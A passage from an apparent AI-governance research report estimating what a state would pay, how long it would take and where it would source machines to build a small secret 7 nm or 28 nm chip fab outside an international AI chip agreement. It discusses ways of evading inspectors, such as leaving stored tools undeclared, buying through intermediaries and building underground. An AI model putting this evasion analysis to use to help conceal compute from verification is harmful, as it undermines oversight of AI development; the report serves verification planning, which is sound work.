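Tesla is planning a fab of about this size. It intends to build a research fab on its Texas campus for roughly $3 billion, with an output of a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors that the fab was "really intended to try out ideas", according to Nenni's *Elon Musk lays out Terafab AI chip project plan*. Chen's *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab* (2026) reports that Tesla had ordered equipment by July 2026.

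If "a few thousand" wafer starts a month means 3,000, Tesla's $3 billion fab would cost $1 billion per thousand monthly wafer starts. That is a poor rate for a commercial plant, but the total is only about a tenth of the price of a leading-edge fab. Tesla's fab is an imperfect guide to the cost of a secret one, because the $3 billion is a target for an unfinished plant and Tesla can order machines openly from the usual suppliers.

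Public research centres, such as imec in Belgium and Albany NanoTech in New York State, run advanced lines on 300 mm wafers without selling chips in volume. They show that engineers can do useful work with a small set of modern machines. But a research line only needs to produce a few good transistors to measure, while a secret fab would have to produce large, working processors month after month. Its engineers would also learn more slowly than those at a busy commercial fab, because they would process fewer wafers.

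Some fabs are far smaller still. The Japanese research institute AIST has developed a "minimal fab" made of small standardised machines, which needs no clean room and processes half-inch wafers one at a time. AIST says that it cuts manufacturing costs for small batches to between a hundredth and a thousandth of the usual level. However, it would be useless for AI chips. The smallest feature it can make is about 0.8 microns, according to the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, and conventional fabs reached that size 30 years earlier. The wafer is also too small, with an area of about 123 mm², compared with 814 mm² for a single H100 processor die.

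### What TSMC is paying in Arizona

TSMC's site in Phoenix, Arizona, is a useful guide to the cost of advanced fabs because the company has announced both budgets and capacities. Its first fab there, for the 5 nm family of processes, was planned to cost around $12 billion and start about 20,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab*. That is about $600 million per thousand monthly wafer starts.

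TSMC (2022) announced a second fab, for 3 nm chips, which raised the total cost to about $40 billion. Together the two fabs would start 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. The second fab therefore accounts for $28 billion and 30,000 wafers a month, or about $930 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity.

The plan has since grown. The US subsidy agency's summary of its award to TSMC, published by NIST, lists three fabs for more than $65 billion. In July 2026 TSMC raised its commitment from $165 billion to $265 billion, which will pay for 12 fabs and packaging plants, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump put the total at $365 billion in December, but TSMC replied that this counted the July increase twice, according to Faisal's *TSMC Breaks Ground on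 Fifth Arizona Fab* (2026).

These larger totals don't include capacities, so they can't be converted to a cost per unit of capacity. TechSpot puts the cost of building and equipping a fab for the newest process, 2 nm, at $25 billion to $35 billion. If such a fab started 25,000 wafers a month, that would be $1 billion to $1.4 billion per thousand wafers of monthly capacity.

TSMC says that building a fab in the United States costs four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to Digital Citizen's *TSMC Says US Chip Fabs Cost Up to Five Times More*. That ratio can't apply to the total cost, because a scanner costs about the same anywhere. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* calculates that TSMC pays less than 10% more to process a wafer in Arizona. When a reader objected that TechInsights' own cost model showed a gap of more than double, Hutcheson (2025) replied that the lower figure compares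 two hypothetical fabs with the same capacity, age and equipment, whereas real fabs differ in all three.

Suppose the building accounts for a fifth of a fab's cost in Taiwan and the machines for the rest. If the building costs 4.5 times as much in Arizona and the machines cost the same, the whole fab costs 1.7 times as much there. If built in Taiwan, TSMC's Arizona fabs would then have cost about $350 million per thousand wafer starts at 5 nm and $550 million at 3 nm.

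### Costs from 28 nm to 2 nm

Fabs for older processes cost less, though the announced figures vary widely. In 2021 SMIC announced a Shanghai fab for 28 nm and older chips that would cost about $8.9 billion and start 100,000 wafers a month, or $89 million per thousand monthly wafer starts. TSMC and its partners expect to pay more than €10 billion for a fab in Dresden, Germany, that would start 40,000 wafers a month on 28 nm to 12 nm processes, or more than €250 million per thousand. The Memory Guy's example of a NAND flash fab falls between them, at $130 million per thousand.

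The same article gives a way to estimate running costs. If depreciation is half the cost of a wafer, everything else (staff, power, chemicals, spare parts) makes up the other half. If the owner writes off the fab over five years, annual depreciation is a fifth of the fab's initial cost, and annual running costs are about the same.

The table applies these assumptions to a large fab in a country where construction is cheap. The figures for 14 nm and 7 nm are interpolations. Those in the last row come from TSMC's 3 nm plan, so a 2 nm fab would cost more.

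| Process node | Building | Tools | Total to build | Running cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 28 nm | $25m | $105m | $130m | $25m |
| 14 nm | $40m | $160m | $200m | $40m |
| 7 nm | $55m | $215m | $270m | $55m |
| 5 nm | $70m | $280m | $350m | $70m |
| 2–3 nm | $110m | $440m | $550m | $110m |

*Cost per thousand wafer starts a month, at commercial scale.*

The table leaves out the cost of developing the process, which is the same for a fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month as for one with 100,000. SMIC spent about $700 million on research and development in 2023, the year its second 7 nm-class process reached volume production, though that also covered its other processes. TSMC, which works on the newest nodes, spent more than $6 billion in 2024. Even Musk's companies plan to use a process from Intel for Terafab, the giant fab that would follow Tesla's research fab, rather than develop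 their own.

A state whose declared fabs already run a 7 nm process would save much of this, since its engineers could take the recipe with them, though they would still have to make it work on a different set of machines.

### An estimate for 2,000 wafers a month

The following estimate covers two small fabs, one at 28 nm and one at 7 nm, each starting 2,000 wafers a month for three years. Both could use DUV lithography alone.

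| Item | 28 nm | 7 nm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chipmaking machines | $0.9bn | $1.6bn |
| Building | $0.3bn | $0.4bn |
| Process development | $0.5bn | $2.0bn |
| Three years of running costs | $0.9bn | $1.5bn |
| Memory and packaging | $0.4bn | $2.5bn |
| **Total without secrecy** | **$3.0bn** | **$8.0bn** |
| **Total with secrecy** | **$4.5–6bn** | **$12–16bn** |

The machines are the best-supported part of the estimate. If four fifths of the $13 billion for the Memory Guy's NAND flash fab was spent on machines, and it had as many machines as SMT2020, each would cost about $8 million. The 7 nm fab has 200 machines at that price. The 28 nm fab has 150 at $6 million each, because its process has fewer steps and it can use older models.

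The 7 nm fab's building and machines cost $1 billion per thousand wafer starts, nearly four times the commercial rate in the previous table. Tesla expects to pay close to the same amount. The ratio also fits the machine counts in SMT2020, where a very small fab needed four to five times as many machines per wafer.

Developing a 7 nm process costs roughly three years of SMIC's research budget, and developing a 28 nm process costs a quarter of that. Running the fab each year costs a quarter as much as the building and machines, rather than a fifth, because a small fab can't reduce its staff in proportion to its output.

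For the 7 nm fab, the last item covers a memory line with about 5,500 wafer starts a month, at 1.5 times the NAND flash price, plus its running costs and $0.6 billion for packaging. A state that had stockpiled HBM could avoid most of this cost. The 28 nm estimate assumes slower chips with ordinary memory, which the state could buy.

The total for 7 nm could easily be wrong by a factor of two. It would be lower if the state already had a working process and a stock of memory, and much higher if the state had to develop the machines itself.

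### Secrecy and a second set of suppliers

The estimate multiplies the total cost by 1.5 to 2 for secrecy. This range is a guess, because there is no public record of a secret fab, but secrecy would clearly add a lot to the cost. The owner can't seek competing bids or share a gas plant with a neighboring factory. It needs a large stock of spare parts and its own repair engineers, and it has to pay for delays that an ordinary customer could resolve by calling the supplier.

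Secret suppliers could cost much more than that. Baker suggests that inspectors look for undeclared fabs by monitoring the machines and materials that the suppliers of declared fabs sell. If they did this well, a secret fab would need suppliers that nobody was watching, and those suppliers would face the same problem of scale as the fab. Toolmakers normally spread the cost of designing a machine over many sales, but a company that served one secret fab might build only two. *Photolithography Control System* notes that even in the open market, a manufacturer may build fewer than a hundred of one lithography model, and sometimes fewer than ten.

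If a state had to develop, say, 100 kinds of machine at $200 million each, it would spend $20 billion before the fab processed its first wafer. EUV alone might use up much of that. The state would also need photoresists, gases, photomasks and blank wafers. IAPS points out that China is trying to reproduce domestically a supply chain that spans Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States.

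China has already paid part of this cost for commercial reasons. A network of fabs linked to Huawei aims to build domestic capacity in processors, memory, packaging and optics, and SemiAnalysis estimated that it would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment. According to American Affairs, by 2028 every new fab in China will probably be able to run with half its tools made domestically. A state in that position could equip a secret fab by diverting machines from existing toolmakers without inspectors noticing. This is cheaper than creating new toolmakers but leaves more evidence.

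### Could a state afford it?

Money would not be the main obstacle for a large state. By late 2023 China had given its chip industry tens of billions of dollars through one national fund and was reportedly planning another of $41 billion. The 7 nm project would cost about a third of the new fund. The United States awarded TSMC $6.6 billion in grants and offered up to $5 billion in loans for Arizona alone. Some of China's earlier funding went to corruption and waste, according to IAPS, so a secret project might get less for its budget than these calculations assume.

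Governments have also spent this much in secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion at the time, or around $30 billion in today's money. That is twice the estimate for the 7 nm fab, and roughly enough for the cheaper version of that fab plus the illustrative $20 billion for new toolmakers.

The chips might not be unusually expensive. At a 50% yield, a 7 nm fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month could make about 430,000 H100e a year, if its chips were as good as the Ascend 950. If it took three years to make that many, each H100e would cost between $28,000 and $37,000, compared with about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025. A secret fab can be very inefficient and still match that price, because Nvidia charges far more for a chip than it costs to make.

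Buying chips before an agreement starts would still be faster and safer than building a secret fab, and it would avoid the risk of low yields. In 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy AI chips for American spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). At 2025 prices, that would buy almost 290,000 H100s.

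The newspaper learned of the request from current and former officials, so even a state that can easily afford $16 billion may find it hard to spend the money on some 200 specialised machines without anyone noticing. Scher and Thiergart expect covert AI projects to leave a substantial money trail, and suggest that intelligence agencies follow purchases of chips, raw materials and other components.

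## How long does it take to build a fab and install its machines?

A state would probably need two to four years to build a small secret fab, install its machines and finish the first test wafers. Companies in Taiwan and China have built much larger fabs in less than two years, but they could openly hire experienced contractors and bring in engineers from the machines' manufacturers. The estimate assumes that the machines arrive on time and excludes the time needed to raise yield.

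### From an empty site to the first wafers

A typical Intel fab has four levels, 1,200 chipmaking tools and 1,500 pieces of utility equipment, according to Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works*. The chipmaking tools stand in a clean room, a hall with constantly filtered air, and the other three levels support it.

The builders first need a site with reliable power and water and very little vibration. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites estimates that a modern fab uses about five million gallons of water a day. A leading-edge fab can also use as much electricity as 50,000 homes, or roughly 55 megawatts. A fab with 200 tools might need only 5 to 10 megawatts, so it probably wouldn't have to wait for a new power station, but it would still need an uninterrupted supply. When the Texas grid failed in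 February 2021, several chip factories stopped for weeks, and Samsung alone lost more than $270 million.

Next, the builders put up the shell, which includes a heavy concrete floor that damps vibration. They then build the clean room and install the systems that supply ultrapure water, gases and chemicals and remove waste. The pipes between these systems and the tools are hard to plan, because engineers can't size or route them until they know which tool will go where. Contractors save time by assembling the pipes on racks elsewhere and bringing the racks in whole, according to JE Dunn, an American construction company. Each connection point has to pass a quality check before its tool is installed.

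Most tools arrive in tens of crates, and a specialist team from the manufacturer needs several weeks to install each one, according to Hamling's *Tooling up the CHIPS Act*, a Deloitte article. An EUV machine weighs 180 tons and fills 150 crates. Herbert Blaschitz of Exyte, which has worked on close to 300 fabs, said in a talk reported by Semiconductor Digest that each tool has about 50 connections to the building. At that rate, a fab with 200 tools would have around 10,000 connections.

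Engineers then qualify each tool by running test wafers through it and checking that the results stay within tight limits. They must do this before they can send a wafer through the whole process, which usually takes two or three months on an advanced node.

The table gives typical durations for commercial fabs. The figures for the middle three stages come from Supplyics' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis* and iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*. These figures are only a rough guide, because both companies sell services to the industry and neither explains how it arrived at its numbers.

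| Stage | Typical duration | What has to be ready first |
|---|---:|---|
| Design and permits | A few months to two years | Choice of process and tools |
| Shell | 12–18 months | Site and permits |
| Clean room, water and gas systems | 6–12 months | Enclosed building, tool layout |
| Installing and qualifying tools | 6–15 months | Clean area, approved connections |
| First complete test wafers | 2–3 months | At least one working tool of every type |

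These stages would take 26 to 48 months if done one after another, not counting design and permits. VerWey found an average of about 22 months from the start of construction to production, so builders must overlap them. They can order tools and assemble pipe racks while the concrete sets, and install tools in a finished part of the clean room while crews work on the rest.

Some steps can't overlap. Workers can't install tools until the hall is free of dust, and the fab can't finish a wafer until every type of tool works. The wait for tools is worse for a secret fab without duplicate machines, because it would need its last machine to arrive before it could finish any wafers.

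### Build times around the world

VerWey's study covers about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. Japan was fastest, averaging 584 days from the start of construction to production, followed by South Korea with 620 and Taiwan with 654. China averaged 701 days, the Americas 736 and Southeast Asia 781.

In the United States, the average time to build a fab rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new projects fell from 55 to 22. Chinese projects became faster with practice, averaging 747 days in the 2000s and 675 in the 2010s, when companies built 95 fabs there. Taiwan averaged 642 days in the 2010s.

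A smaller fab isn't necessarily quicker to build. Chinese fabs designed for at least 100,000 wafer starts a month took 655 days on average, less than the Chinese average for fabs of all sizes. In Taiwan, the largest fabs took 731 days, about eleven weeks longer than the Taiwanese average. These comparisons mix different decades and kinds of chip, but they give little reason to expect that a fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month would take a small fraction of the usual time.

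VerWey also cautions that foreign companies, such as Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, owned most of the large advanced fabs in China. The speed at which these fabs were built therefore reflects both Chinese construction and foreign experience of running fabs. A secret Chinese project could use the same builders, but its process engineers would have to come from Chinese companies.

Newer figures from Exyte show a wider gap between countries. Blaschitz said a fab takes 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe, while one very large fab in Taiwan took about 20. Exyte's figures include permits and design, which VerWey leaves out. That probably explains most of the difference between Exyte's 38 months for the United States and VerWey's 918 days (about 30 months).

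TSMC is now trying to build even faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 it announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan, where it plans to start production in the first half of 2028, according to Liu's *TSMC to Add a New 3nm Fab as AI Orders Pile up*. That would be at most 20 months after the announcement. TSMC already runs this process in Tainan, so it has little to learn before production starts.

### Arizona, Kumamoto, Nanjing and Hokkaido

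Individual fabs vary more than the national averages suggest.

| Fab | Process | Construction began | Volume production | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| TSMC Nanjing | 16 nm | July 2016 | First half of 2018 | 18–23 |
| TSMC Kumamoto, first fab | 22–28 nm | April 2022 | December 2024 | 32 |
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm | April 2021 | Late 2024 | 42–44 |
| Rapidus, Hokkaido | 2 nm | September 2023 | Planned for October 2027 to March 2028 | 49–54 |

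TSMC's fab in Nanjing is a good example of fast construction in China. The company was copying a process it already ran in Taiwan, planned for only 20,000 wafers a month, and had normal access to foreign machines and the engineers who install them.

TSMC took about twice as long in Arizona, although it was again using a process it knew. The first fab was a year late, according to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Part of the delay came from a shortage of workers who could install the tools. By July 2026 the fab was contributing to profits while still increasing its output, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026).

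TSMC's schedule for its second Arizona fab gives an estimate for the last stages alone. Chen reported that TSMC would start moving in tools in the fourth quarter of 2026. Volume production should follow in the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If TSMC keeps to this schedule, it will take 7 to 14 months to install and qualify the tools and reach volume production. The third fab should receive its first tools in September 2027. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on December 4, 2026, and has given no production date for it.

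TSMC and its partners opened their first fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in February 2024, 22 months after construction began. The fab took another ten months to reach volume production. A magnitude 7 earthquake struck the area in July 2026. Joseph Chen reported in *TSMC* (2026) that the fab's utilities were working normally the next day, but staff still had to inspect and recalibrate the tools.

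TSMC is building a second fab next door. It originally planned to make 48,000 wafers a month there, mostly with 6 nm to 12 nm processes, but in February 2026 it switched to 3 nm. The Japanese government approved the new plan in October, according to Newtalk新聞's *台積電在熊本建3奈米廠 日本批准補助資格* (2026). The first phase will make 6,000 wafers a month, only three times as many as the secret fab considered here, and production should start in December 2028, 34 months after the change of plan. Commercial caution may explain some of that time, since the final capacity depends on how much the government pays.

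### Rapidus

Rapidus is the closest public example of a state trying to create an advanced chipmaker from nothing. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022. The Japanese government has since given it about $15 billion, according to 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. That is about what the secret 7 nm fab would cost. Rapidus licensed its 2 nm technology from IBM, which had made 2 nm transistors in a laboratory but doesn't mass-produce chips.

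Rapidus broke ground in Chitose, Hokkaido, in September 2023 and started its pilot line only 19 months later, in April 2025. By July 2026 it had a working EUV machine and a prototype 2 nm transistor, though no customer had committed to buying in volume, according to James's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026).

Turning the pilot line into a factory has been harder. Shilov's *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (November 2026) reported that the company could make working transistors but was having trouble combining them into cells of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor. Every AI chip contains a great deal of SRAM, so a fab can't produce AI chips until it can make SRAM that works.

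On December 3 Rapidus delayed mass production of its high-performance chips for AI data centres to the year starting April 2028, or later, according to Faisal's *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (2026). It still plans to make simpler chips, for uses such as cars and robots, between October 2027 and March 2028. A Rapidus executive blamed the delay on customers' growing demands, which have slowed work on the design rules needed to lay out a chip.

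If Rapidus meets its new schedule, it will have taken 19 months to construct the building and install the first machines, then at least another 30 months to get from the pilot line to volume production of its simpler chips, or at least 36 months for its AI chips. This is strong evidence that a newcomer can build an advanced fab long before it can mass-produce chips in it.

A secret fab would have an easier target than Rapidus if it used a 7 nm process that the state's engineers already knew. Its only customer could also accept a fixed design rather than keep asking for improvements. But Rapidus has had help from IBM and foreign toolmakers throughout, and a secret fab would have neither.

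### What a secret project would gain and lose

A government can approve its own construction, so a secret project would avoid the delays that reviews and local protests cause for commercial fabs. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* explains that a planned fab in the United States must pass local, state and federal reviews before work begins. Tom's Hardware describes reviews and protests that held up chip plants for Micron, SK Hynix and the packaging company Amkor, with some permits taking two years. A secret project would also avoid commercial delays, such as when Samsung slowed its Texas fab while it waited for subsidies.

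Subtracting two years from the averages above would be a mistake, though, because VerWey's figures start when construction does and so already exclude most of the time spent on permits. Taiwan's fast total in the Exyte comparison includes permits, but they take little time there.

A state could also speed up construction by paying for night shifts and for spare pumps and pipes in case some arrive broken. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* says American builders are slow partly because they don't usually work around the clock. But Blaschitz attributes Taiwan's speed mainly to experience. Taiwanese workers build fabs all the time and "know what they are doing", so their construction drawings include only half the detail of Western ones.

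A secret project would have trouble hiring people with experience building fabs. Even in the open market, few American builders have this experience, according to McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs*. China has built so many fabs that it has far more experienced builders, and it could probably staff a small project from state-controlled companies. A country that had never built a fab would have to train workers on the job or bring in foreigners.

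Losing the toolmakers' engineers could add more time. Suppose each of 200 tools takes a team four weeks to install and qualify, or 800 team-weeks in total. Forty teams could finish in 20 weeks, twenty teams in 40 weeks, and ten teams in 80 weeks, or about a year and a half. Real teams specialise in certain tools and can't always replace one another, so the work would take longer. A team that has never installed a particular tool would also need more than four weeks.

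The state might put the fab inside an existing building or underground. An existing building could save much of the 12 to 18 months that a shell normally takes. But few buildings are suitable, because the clean room needs a very stable floor and a lot of space above and below it for fans, pipes and pumps, and the conversion could take as long as building a new shell. An underground fab would first need a large excavation, and its builders would have to bring in clean air and remove heat through a limited number of openings. An extra year seems plausible, but this is a guess because there is no public record of an advanced fab underground.

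### A range for the whole job

Chinese and Taiwanese fabs of the 2010s, which took 21 to 22 months, are the best starting point. Design work before construction would add three to six months if the state were using a known process. Having only ten installation teams rather than twenty could add another nine months. The total is 24 to 37 months for a state with experienced builders and a suitable site above ground.

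Either an underground site or an inexperienced workforce would extend the upper figure to about four years. The workforce estimate is inferred from TSMC's first Arizona fab, which took three and a half years even with the world's leading chipmaker in charge. A state with no chip industry could take even longer.

Three years is a reasonable single estimate for a country like China. The time could be closer to two years if the state had a finished building and plenty of engineers who had installed the same tools before. These figures assume the state can get one working machine of every type by the time the clean room is ready.

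## Where would the machines come from?

A state with a large chip industry would probably equip a secret fab with machines it owned before the agreement began, which would add little or no time to a three-year project. Buying them afterwards might add a year. Even for China, designing the lithography scanners domestically could add several years for DUV and up to a decade for EUV.

In a three-year project, the clean room should be ready after about 18 months, and machines that arrive before then don't delay the project. After that, the schedule depends on when the last machine arrives.

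### Machines the state already owns

The simplest way is to buy machines while sales are legal and leave some out of the declaration. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, point out that a supplier can deliver tools to a warehouse and the buyer can later move them into any fab. Foreign governments find it hard to check where the tools end up. American visits to verify exported tools in China need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange, and happen under escort, according to a congressional letter quoted in a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP.

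Stored machines save no time while the building is still under construction. If the state also had a finished building, the machines could help bring the total time closer to two years.

A state could also take machines out of its declared fabs. Disconnecting, moving, reinstalling and requalifying each one might take three to six months, but this could happen during construction. If a country had ten fabs the size of the SMT2020 model, with about 13,000 machines in total, a secret fab with 200 machines would need only 1.5% of them. But if inspectors had a list of every machine in the declared fabs, they would have a good chance of noticing that some were missing. Scanners would be the easiest to account for, since ASML sells only about 130 immersion systems in a typical year and presumably knows who bought them.

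### Buying machines after the agreement starts

Toolmakers build most large machines to order, and delivery takes longer when the industry is booming. The delivery times below are rough estimates for an ordinary customer in a normal market. The last column, from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026), gives the share of Chinese fabs' purchases that went to Chinese toolmakers.

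| Machine | Ordinary delivery time | Chinese-made share, 2025 |
|---|---:|---|
| EUV scanner | 12–24 months | None on sale |
| Immersion DUV scanner | 12–18 months | 18% for all lithography |
| Etching and deposition | 6–12 months | Over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 6–12 months | 25% |

Waits may well be longer in 2026, since Naura, China's largest toolmaker, had a backlog stretching into 2027. Even so, a buyer who ordered openly on the first day would have nearly everything by the time the clean room was ready.

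A secret buyer would have to rely on second-hand machines or on companies that hide the real customer. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes international banks regularly auctioning old equipment, and reports that China's EUV project has bought second-hand parts, sometimes through intermediaries.

A used machine can arrive sooner than a new one, but the buyer has to wait for the right model to come up for sale, and has to do so for every type. Suppose a fab needs *n* types, each takes *m* months to find on average, and a purchase is equally likely to succeed in any month. The expected wait for the last one is then:

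T = m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

For 105 types, the sum in brackets is about 5.2. If each search takes three months on average, the last machine arrives after about 16 months, just in time. If each takes six months, the last arrives after 31 months and delays the fab by more than a year. The model is crude because a determined buyer would put more effort into the hard searches. Still, a buyer who finds most machines quickly can wait a long time for the last few.

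### Why scanners are the hardest to replace

Several companies make etching and deposition machines, including Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Naura and AMEC in China. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Chinese machines are already at or near the standard required for advanced chips, though they may process fewer wafers an hour.

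ASML had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV lithography scanners in 2024, and Nikon had the rest. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, written with The Substrate, describes part of what a rival has to reproduce. ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, and one EUV machine has more than 100,000 components. A subsidiary of the German company Zeiss makes the optics. ASML owns 24.9% of the subsidiary and is the only company it works with.

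A new scanner also needs a chipmaker willing to run real wafers through it and report what goes wrong. A TSMC director described the company's engineers and ASML's as "one team" during the development of EUV. Chinese fabs had little reason to work this way with a domestic supplier while they could buy ASML's machines, which gave better yields. SMEE, the older of China's two main scanner companies, built a prototype scanner for 90 nm chips in 2011 and has sold almost no scanners of that kind since.

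Chinese makers of tools other than scanners had an easier start. Patel and colleagues report that Chinese fabs often place a domestic machine beside its foreign equivalent and run the same experiments on both, which gives the domestic maker calibration data. The fabs can now do this with scanners too, but they are starting much later.

### China's stock of DUV scanners

China already has several hundred DUV machines, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. China accounted for 70% of its DUV sales that year, so Fedasiuk and Torres infer that Chinese buyers acquired close to 90 of the 129, worth $5 billion to $7 billion. The AI Futures Project puts China's total at about 180 DUV machines for 2021 to 2024. That figure presumably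 includes only immersion scanners, since 70% of ASML's DUV shipments in 2024 alone would be about 260 machines.

The AEI report estimates that the 90 scanners alone could support several million 7 nm wafer starts. This looks somewhat high:

1. A scanner that prints 275 wafers an hour without stopping makes 2.4 million exposures a year.
2. A 7 nm process has more than 80 lithography steps, and about a dozen of them need two to four exposures, so each wafer needs roughly 100.
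3. Ninety scanners could therefore supply about 2.2 million wafers a year, or 1.5 million if they worked 70% of the time.

The fabs could raise that total by printing the coarser layers on older machines. Either way, the total is far more than Huawei needs. The company's target for 2026 was 1.6 million processor dies. About 80 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer, so even if just a fifth worked, Huawei would need only 100,000 wafers. China uses most of its scanners for other chips, but it could easily spare enough for AI processors.

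Two scanners, enough for the secret fab considered here, would be about 2% of what China probably bought in 2024.

### The Huawei network

Huawei lost access to TSMC's factories in September 2020 and began building its own supply chain. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of companies went from buying almost no foreign chipmaking equipment in 2022 to being the world's fourth-largest customer in 2024. More than half of the equipment came from American companies.

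The network could do this because US rules restricted named companies rather than the whole country. Pengjin, a start-up that was not on the US blacklist, could import nearly all advanced Western tools while it built a clean room across the street from PXW, a blacklisted maker of advanced processors.

A well-funded, state-backed group therefore needs about two years to equip a whole set of fabs when foreign companies are willing to sell. A secret project would need far fewer machines but couldn't count on willing sellers.

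Huawei has since become an organiser as well as a buyer. It invests in lithography suppliers and helps them get their machines into fabs such as SMIC's, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays Financial Times reporting. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes the same role. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that the work involves thousands of vendors and customers and needs "a central orchestrating power". Huawei denies any affiliation with SiCarrier, the toolmaker whose offshoot Yuliangsheng helped develop China's first advanced DUV scanner.

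### Home-made DUV scanners

In July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion scanners. The company, Aishengna, planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, so "mass production" overstates the scale. Aishengna was founded in 2023 and has absorbed engineering teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. SMIC and two other chipmakers were due to test its first scanners.

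These scanners still depend on foreign parts, so China can't yet keep making them if those parts run out. Many important components come from Japan, and late deliveries have held output to about five machines. Stanciuc reports that the flagship scanner uses Zeiss lenses, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

It is also unclear whether the scanners can make 7 nm chips. They reportedly can if the fab prints each fine layer in several passes, as SMIC does with ASML's machines. But the design resembles an ASML model from 2008, and according to another Tom's Hardware article, going below 10 nm would require redesigned scanners and several more years of work.

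Forecasts for Chinese scanners differ by several years. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion scanners in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project forecasts large-scale commercial use of Chinese scanners at 7 nm in the mid-2030s, with a range from 2032 to 2038. It reached this date mainly by assuming that China will take as long as ASML did. ASML needed eight years to get from a machine like Yuliangsheng's prototype to one capable of 7 nm, and TSMC then took another three years to begin commercial production.

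The forecasts are partly about different things, since a factory can produce many scanners before any of them prints 7 nm chips commercially. The AI Futures Project's forecast, published in June, also predates the news about Aishengna by a month. That news doesn't refute the forecast, because five machines for testing are far from commercial production.

A secret fab doesn't need commercial scale, though. Suppose a Chinese scanner prints 100 wafers an hour, works half the time and makes 80 exposures per wafer. It could then support about 450 wafers a month, so a fab with 2,000 wafer starts a month would need five scanners. Five is Aishengna's entire planned output for 2026 and a quarter of its plan for 2027. A few scanners good enough for a small 7 nm fab might exist between 2029 and 2032, several years before Chinese scanners could compete with ASML's.

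### When might China have EUV?

China's prototype EUV machine has generated EUV light since early 2025, but Reuters reported in December 2025 that it had not yet made a working chip. The official goal for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

A prototype that makes working chips is not yet a production machine. ASML had its first EUV prototype in 2001 and told Reuters that commercial chips followed only in 2019. If China also took 18 years, it would produce commercial chips in 2043. The AI Futures Project considers the Chinese prototype more advanced than ASML's first one, and roughly equal to the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips with EUV 12 to 14 years after those shipments, in 2020, and the same gap would put China at 2037 to 2039. A second calculation, from the start of each side's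 EUV programme, gives 2038 to 2044. UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV tools within the next decade.

China could beat these dates because it knows which approach worked. It has hired former ASML engineers, whose knowledge Reuters' sources considered close to indispensable, and the state will pay for research that has no commercial case. Powerful AI could shorten the research further, although an agreement might restrict that use. But China could also take longer, because its component makers have less experience than ASML's had, and a delay in one component can hold up the whole machine. SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel predicted "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030, but ASML's machines arguably stayed at that stage for 13 years.

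News from late 2026 doesn't change this assessment much. In October, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai start-up showed a 15-watt light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, reports that it is three to five years from mass production. A research group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts, while ASML's production machines have about 600. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, is similarly cautious.

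Low light-source power is less of a problem for a secret fab than for a company. If speed is proportional to power, a machine with a 100-watt source would print at a sixth of ASML's rate, or about 900 wafers a month under the earlier assumptions for an EUV scanner. Three such machines could supply the small fab. They would still have to print accurately and run for months, which the prototype has not yet done. If the first working chips appear in 2030, a usable machine could be ready in about 2032 at the earliest, though the late 2030s seem more likely.

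### How long do machines run without their makers?

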